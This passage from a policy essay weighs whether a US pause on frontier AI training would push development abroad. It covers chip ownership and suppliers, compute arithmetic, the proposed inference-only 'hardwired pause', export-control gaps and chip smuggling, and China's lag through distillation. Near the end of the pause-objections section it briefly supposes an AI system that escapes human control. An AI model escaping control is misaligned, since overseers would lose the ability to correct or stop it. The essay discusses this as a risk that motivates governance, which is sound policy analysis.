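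The ownership figures are close to the location figures, but they cover different sets of chips because the big American companies often build abroad. A pause that bound American companies both at home and abroad would apply to at least 71% of the world's compute.

Many leading developers own hardly any chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. To train abroad, such a developer would need a cloud provider willing to rent it chips there, and the largest providers are American.

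Most chips also do something other than train frontier models. An Epoch researcher guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 17.1 million in the world, so by that guess the three companies had less than a quarter of them. A training pause would leave the other chips working, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had switched them to training.

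### Who can make them

Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, but it does not manufacture them. A factory prints the design on silicon using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which draws very fine circuits with light. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, lists most of the bottleneck suppliers in the table, and an article in Mint names the mirror supplier.

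| Step | Suppliers | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss | Germany |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Making the processor | TSMC, almost all | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival of similar scale | Taiwan |

These companies would be hard to replace. Shipping one ASML machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. It also concludes that governments could, in the worst case, halt production altogether because so few plants exist.

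The chips also need high-purity quartz, which comes from a handful of places, and refined rare earths, which come mainly from China. China therefore controls a bottleneck in chip production too.

### How many chips one training run needs

Suppose a company wants to train a model using 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a plausible amount for a leading model of 2025. Each of its chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, but averages only 40% of that because it spends much of its time waiting for data.

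1. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
2. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.
3. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 3.1 × 10²¹ gives about 160,000 chips.

Training a leading model now takes more computation than in this example. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. If each chip was about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and the training lasted five months, doing the same work in 90 days would take about 420,000 H100s. At the same 40% efficiency, the training would total about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

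The next table compares both runs with the number of chips in each region. The American and European figures are the shares from Phillips-Robins and colleagues multiplied by Stanford HAI's world total. The Chinese figure comes from Epoch's estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up about a third of China's compute. The last row is the remainder of the world total.

| Place | Stock (H100-equivalents) | Share needed for the 160,000-chip run | Share needed for an Astra-sized run |
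|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 12.8 million | 1% | 3% |
| China | about 2 million | 8% | 21% |
| European Union | under 855,000 | over 19% | over 49% |
| Everywhere else | about 1.5 million | 11% | 28% |

The figures are rough, but a company couldn't leave the United States and rent an Astra-sized cluster in Europe. It would need half the chips in the EU, which are spread over many sites and in use by other customers. "Everywhere else" includes the Gulf, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South-East Asia, so any one country in that group would have far fewer chips than the total.

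The company could build a new site instead. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of a data centre roughly doubles that, so a site with 160,000 of them needs about 225 megawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from project approval to running chips at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A six-month pause like the one proposed in the 2023 open letter would end long before the new site opened. Relocation is a risk mainly under a pause of two years or more, or for companies that already have large sites abroad.

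New production makes the 160,000 chips look less scarce. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google, roughly enough each week to equip the example run. A country could host a 2025-sized run fairly soon if suppliers and the governments that license exports let it buy even a small part of this output.

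### Why AI is harder to move than asbestos or cigarettes

Amatex could get everything it needed to make asbestos cloth in Mexico, and so many countries mined asbestos that no single government could have cut off the supply. Asian state monopolies were already making cigarettes when the American companies arrived. By contrast, an AI company that lost access to TSMC's chips could not get chips of the same quality elsewhere. The closest parallel is tetraethyl lead, which only one company still made by 2010.

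AI chips are also in short supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how chip designers compete for limited capacity in processors, memory and packaging. A company that moved abroad without its clusters would have to wait for new ones.

Large-scale training is also harder to hide than asbestos mills and roadside cigarette stalls, which were small enough for inspectors to miss. Fithian points out that businesses declare expensive computers to the tax authorities so they can deduct the cost, which creates a record of the hardware. The site where OpenAI trained Astra is larger than Central Park. A government or company that cheated would have to train on a hundred thousand chips for months while pretending to use them for something else.

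These features do more to prevent AI development from moving abroad than to stop development already under way there. Foreign developers that already have chips could keep training on them without moving or importing anything.

### What could end the concentration

*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that tracking new chips is much easier than tracking chips already sold. It rates several changes as difficult or almost impossible to reverse.

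**More efficient training.** If better algorithms halved the computation needed to train a given model every year, the example run would need 80,000 chips after one year and 20,000 after three. Many ordinary commercial sites could supply 20,000. *How to Catch a GPU* finds no cluster size at which enforcement suddenly fails, but accepts that cheats could get the chips more easily as the number needed falls. They could also train one model across many small sites, much as underground miners in China spread out their machines. *The Closing Window* lists such distributed training among the developments that would be difficult to undo.

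Efficiency gains help a developer that is behind reach the old frontier more than they help any developer move past it. A developer that wanted to go well beyond Astra would still use as many chips as it could get, so large clusters would remain the place to look for the most dangerous runs.

Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Fithian says China makes the second-best type of lithography machine but still buys some components abroad. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, the commentator Heffernan cites a think-tank estimate that 26% of the chips made at China's main chip factory are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC. He also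 notes that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun small-scale production of high-bandwidth memory, which could remove one of Huawei's main limits.

China is unlikely to supply chips to other countries soon, since it cannot make enough for itself. But AI progress does not depend only on compute. Chinese developers have a small fraction of the hardware that American ones have, yet ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they trail by only about six or seven months.

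**Building abroad with American approval.** Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that speed decides where companies build data centres. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, or 5.5% of its value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The United States ranked second of ten countries, behind the UAE, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. An American moratorium could therefore make several foreign sites more profitable than American ones.

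The UAE's lead is fragile because of the war with Iran, whose military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned site in the UAE. If a long war delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the UAE would fall to sixth in the model.

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November requires licences to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the rule exempts buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipments each month. The rule is meant to stop chips from being diverted to China, so American companies can still equip sites in South-East Asia. Under a training pause, the exemption would let them build up the compute they needed to train abroad.

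ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's compute, and about a third of the compute suited to training its most advanced models. In April, Epoch AI noted that American export controls generally permitted this. The November rule applies once a foreign data centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s, and it treats a site that won't identify its customers as a possible violator. It does not yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

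Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be enough for the example run four times over, if anyone could gather the chips in one place. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

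In October 2026 American police arrested the owner of a Californian server business. Prosecutors allege that the business used false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that export controls govern sales but don't check where the chips end up, and that in each recent case investigators pieced the route together months or years later.

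Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks on where chips are, who uses them and what for, which could close several of these gaps. They think governments could introduce the checks within about a year. They propose that exporters and private auditors do much of the work, because the American export-control bureau is short of staff. Until these checks are in place, officials can count chips as they leave the factory but know much less about where those chips are.

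### The "hardwired pause"

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a way to stop frontier training for about ten years. Manufacturers would stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

The design relies on a difference between training and inference. Training runs a model on an example, measures the error, works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and writes the new weights to memory, over and over. Inference needs only the first of these steps. A chip could restrict the operations that only training needs, or it could have the weights of one approved model built permanently into its circuits, so that nobody could change them.

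Chips of the second kind already exist. The American chip company AMD agreed to buy Taalas, a Canadian firm that makes them, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*. Customers have had little reason to buy hardware tied to one model, because a better model soon comes out. Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Wesley Holliday, argue in Mint that a pause would make such chips more attractive because the best models would stop changing.

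Under the plan, governments would also register existing chips and verify that nobody used them for training until inference-only chips could replace them. Countries could keep internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training-capable chips openly for declared work.

The proposal deals with leakage in a way that a data-centre moratorium cannot. Krueger (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that inference-only chips could not advance the frontier even if they were stolen or smuggled abroad. Governments could therefore let companies sell them almost anywhere, and other countries could use AI but not develop it further. A developer that moved to Malaysia would find plenty of new chips there but could not train models on them.

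A pause enforced through the supply of AI chips would need several governments to agree. Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that the researchers studied only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can check on the other. He thought the United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining. Even if both agreed, the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea would have to cooperate, because their companies make the parts. Fithian said suppliers could slow a superpower that refused, but imposing a pause on one would be much harder than getting its agreement.

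### Objections to the hardwired pause

China may not want it. In December, *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers were resisting calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, and preferred targeted safeguards. Holliday himself said political willingness might be the hardest part, though he thought damaging cyberattacks could change it quickly.

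Krueger writes that more than 99.9% of existing chips could be "located and governed". If so, governments would miss at most about 17,000 of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI estimates exist, too few for a frontier training run. But smugglers have probably moved about 660,000 into China, or about 4% of that total. So Krueger's claim seems to depend on China helping to find the smuggled chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday concede that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census of chips.

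*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a problem with pause agreements in general. If compute keeps growing while everyone obeys, a country that secretly resumes training catches up with the frozen frontier faster. Suppose a secret run would take a year when the pause begins and the country's compute doubles annually. After two years the same run would take three months, leaving rivals much less time to notice and respond. A hardwired pause partly solves this problem, because the new chips would not help a country that cheated and the old ones would gradually wear out. But it does not stop researchers from improving algorithms, and the three writers in Mint accept that cheating would get easier as training became more efficient.

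AI might also keep improving on inference-only chips. *The Closing Window* lists "new paradigms and inference scaling" among the almost irreversible developments. If companies could make an old model much more capable by running it for longer on each problem, they could improve AI without training, and a limit on training would not address part of the danger.

Built-in weights also create a safety problem. Taalas says it can update the model by changing two layers of the chip, but only before the chip leaves the factory. If a company found a dangerous flaw in an approved model, it would have to replace the chips already in use or switch them off.

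In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported for NPR that critics of a slowdown argue it would protect the largest laboratories just as smaller ones are catching up. The objection is especially strong here because the models that regulators approved at the start would run on nearly every new chip for ten years. The writers in Mint agree that developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them.

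The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* attacked the nuclear analogy in August, before the proposal appeared. It noted that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and credited American military protection, more than the treaty, with keeping the number low. The researchers read the same history as a reason to try. Four countries in more than fifty years is a fairly good record for a nuclear treaty, but an AI pause may need a better one. If the fear is a system that escapes human control, one successful violation could be enough to produce it.

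### Having a bottleneck and using it

Britain and the United States could have stopped the last maker of tetraethyl lead from exporting it, and neither did. Governments with influence over AI chips have a much larger financial incentive to let sales continue. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion this year on computing clusters, and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands profit from supplying them. None of these governments has proposed halting production.

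Many people who want to use the chip bottleneck hope it will help their side win the AI race. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call on democracies to work together to dominate the whole AI supply chain. They do not ask for a faster build-out overall, but their plan would put the chips in friendly countries, including some that a paused American company might move to.

The rule of 16 November shows how far enforcement depends on politics. ChinaTalk reports that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, which the Commerce Department must enforce. A week later, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had stepped down as chief executive during a scandal over diverted chips. ChinaTalk doubts whether Commerce will enforce the rule.

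A pause hardwired into chips would depend less on continued enforcement. A president can quickly revoke an export order, as Reagan did with Carter's, but factories that had switched to inference-only chips would need time to switch back. The hard decision would come at the beginning, when the chip makers had the most to lose.

Governments may also use up their leverage before they agree on a pause, as Purser warned. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, in The Straits Times, reports that executives at Tencent and Alibaba recently told investors they expect Chinese laboratories to rely more on domestic chips. Heffernan, citing Reuters, writes that Chinese regulators have told data-centre projects that received state money to use only domestic chips. Each order that goes to Huawei instead of Nvidia helps pay for a supply chain that Washington and its allies could not shut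 down.

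## Whether foreign rivals would fill the gap

When Canada stopped mining asbestos, an Indian roofing company could buy fibre from Russia, and the Russian mine needed nothing from Canada to supply it. If the United States paused AI, foreign developers that already have chips could also continue. But for some months they could not offer customers a model as capable as the American ones, and they learn partly from American models. China has more AI chips than any other foreign country, so whether rivals would fill the gap depends mostly on Chinese laboratories.

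Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead (Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Both treat the lead as a fixed amount of time that a slowdown uses up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say people should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed. They separate the progress Chinese laboratories make with their own chips, staff and data from the progress that depends on America, through copying, smuggled chips and espionage. A pause would reduce some of the progress that depends on America.

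### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many test scores into one index of capability. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Any single model's lag is uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored 144.6, with a likely range of 141.0 to 147.2. OpenAI's o3 had passed 144.6 in April, which puts DeepSeek about seven and a half months behind. But American models had passed the bottom of that range by January and did not pass the top until July, so the true lag could be more than ten months or less than five.

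More recent estimates are mostly shorter. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on the same index, according to Epoch AI. The leading open-weight models are Chinese. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that Chinese open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reports. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months.

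These comparisons use public release dates. American companies often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A late-2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, therefore adds about two months to the American lead.

### What copying is worth

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate. It saves the follower a lot of computing. American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries solutions to hard problems and learns from those that work, while a follower can train directly on the finished answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples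 from a stronger model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

ChinaTalk's author estimates what this is worth to China in four steps, using Epoch's lag and an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP):

1. Chinese models trail by about seven months.
2. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
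3. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months.
4. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes.

IFP based the fourth step partly on DeepSeek's published experiments, a kind of evidence that ChinaTalk's author calls scarce. Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but his think tank grew out of IFP, so his agreement is weak confirmation.

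The author thinks 6.5 months is too low, because distillation is only one way to follow a leader. The author calls following a leader "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Chinese laboratories can also use methods that American ones have already proved. They can buy specialised training data for much less once it is a few months old, and pick up ideas from papers, gossip or spies.

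Others think distillation matters much less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that it gives a model a good start but calls it far from the main driver of Chinese progress. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind wrote that its results seemed "impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. But a statement by ByteDance's founder suggests distillation does matter. He told his staff in July that the company would not distil, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. This is only one company, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect.

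### How far the compute figures can be trusted

If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same, then a doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The table applies that rule to other ratios. The last column assumes that copying always recovers half of the lead.

| American compute as a multiple of Chinese | Lead without copying | Lead with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 months | 11 months |
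| 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 | 10 months | 5 months |
| 5 | 7.5 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 6.5 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 1.5 months |

Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute vary widely. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, estimated that the United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones (eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*). In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, a host estimated the American total at more than 30 million H100-equivalents in October 2026. He counted about a million in China and almost another million that Chinese companies rent abroad, but called everyone's numbers hazy.

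At a compute ratio of five, compute alone would explain a lead of seven or eight months, which is what Epoch observes. Copying would then have contributed almost nothing, and a US pause would barely slow China. The ratio between leading laboratories is probably the better measure, since a frontier training run needs many chips at one company, but it is harder to estimate. The conversion into months is also uncertain. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, equated a tenfold advantage with one to two years, while IFP's rule would make it about 11 months.

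### Restricting release, compute or training

In one of the two kinds of slowdown that ChinaTalk's author considers, American laboratories keep building models but test each new one for longer before releasing it. If they held models back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new material to copy, so the real gap would probably stay the same and might widen. But Chinese models would look closer to the American ones on sale, and some customers might switch. The author doubts that Chinese companies would gain all the revenue American companies lost.

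The other slowdown limits inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute shortens the lead less than it might seem. By the rule in the table, if American laboratories gave up half their compute, their lead would fall from about 6.5 months to 5. If copying stayed worth a fixed 6.5 months, the lead would fall to about three. The author concludes that limits on inputs would eliminate a good part of the lead but probably not all of it, and that the United States could therefore regulate without first getting an agreement with China.

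A data-centre moratorium would work more slowly. If American compute stopped growing and Chinese compute doubled every year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 16 to 4 in two years, cutting the American lead from four doublings to two.

A complete halt to frontier training would reduce the American lead much more than either of the author's scenarios. The American frontier would stand still, but existing models would presumably stay on sale, so Chinese laboratories could keep copying them until they had nearly caught up. After that they would have to rely on their own resources. On IFP's figures, those resources alone would bring them level about 13 months after the halt, or 15 if American companies also had two months of unreleased progress. If copying has mattered little, they would catch up in about seven months, or four on Epoch's latest open-weight figure.

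If copying matters as much as IFP thinks, the leakage rate could be negative for a time, because a halt in America would slow progress in China. Something similar happened when South African mines lost their customers because of the European asbestos bans.

American companies may block much of the copying of their models without a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that copiers get 90 to 99% less data than before, though it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China already sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Customers can also still see the steps a model takes when it writes software. If the safeguards did hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months before any pause began, and a pause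 would then do little more to slow China.

### What could make Chinese progress faster

According to IFP, rented foreign compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips a further fifth (Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*). The November licensing rule threatens the rented part. Tencent's president has said that training of its models will slow, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that China's lag could grow to nine months. Yet the arithmetic that suggests the United States would sacrifice little through restraint also limits what chip controls can achieve. If China lost both sources, it would keep about 55% of its compute and, by that arithmetic, be set back only about three months.

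China could replace some of that loss. Middlemen might rent computers in Japan or Kazakhstan, and Chinese companies are said to hold many of Nvidia's older H200 chips in Hong Kong. Alibaba's chief executive says it is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times. Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that export controls persuaded Chinese companies to build the domestic industry that now threatens American suppliers. That industry still has serious problems. Only a fifth of the high-bandwidth memory from China's CXMT is usable, according to the article on chip controls reprinted in the Hindustan Times.

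**Efficiency.** Moonshot has roughly 300 employees, and early assessments put its Kimi K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though behind the best American models. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says its small, very talented team has made up for much of its shortage of compute. Followers can also move quickly once they know something is possible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But a pause would leave followers fewer breakthroughs to reproduce. Laboratories with more compute can also run more experiments, so they should find more efficiency gains of their own.

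If China stole the weights of the best American model, it would immediately catch up with the United States but not move ahead. Normally the stolen model would be out of date within months. During a pause it would remain the most capable in the world, so thieves would have more reason to try and more time to succeed.

Qian cites research finding that, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Qian expects any brain drain to be too small to matter during a slowdown. But the figures come from years when American laboratories were expanding, and a training pause would take away much of what kept researchers there. Investment would help Chinese start-ups, which lose money and depend on investors, but it would not buy them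 chips they are not allowed to have. American engineers and investors would probably find it easier to go to a European company than to a Chinese one.

### How the answer changes with the length of the pause

On most of these estimates, though not the lowest, a six-month halt to training would end before Chinese laboratories caught up. They could be level after a year, and after two they would probably be ahead of the frozen American models, unless chip controls or the lack of new models to copy had slowed them much more than expected from IFP's figures.

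If American companies fell behind during a pause, they would not necessarily stay behind. Most Chinese AI companies publish their best models for anyone to download, so American companies could copy from them when the pause ended, and would have far more compute. This would do little to reassure people who fear losing control of AI, because a Chinese laboratory would already have built the more dangerous system.

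These calculations assume that progress continues at roughly its recent pace, but AI that automates AI research could speed it up. ChinaTalk's author thinks Chinese models are closest to American ones in writing software, which is most of AI research. A Chinese laboratory that automated its research during a pause might pull ahead quickly. But researchers at Chinese laboratories suspect that automated research will need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will not have.

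Over the ten years of the proposed hardwired pause, China's own chip-making would matter more than anything it copies. China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of that type. These are older than the EUV machines it cannot buy, but it can still make AI chips with them. According to ChinaTalk's discussion of lithography, China could match or nearly match the United States in making AI chips within a decade if imports continue at that rate. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict sales and servicing of the machines, but its supporters would still have to persuade allied governments to do the same.
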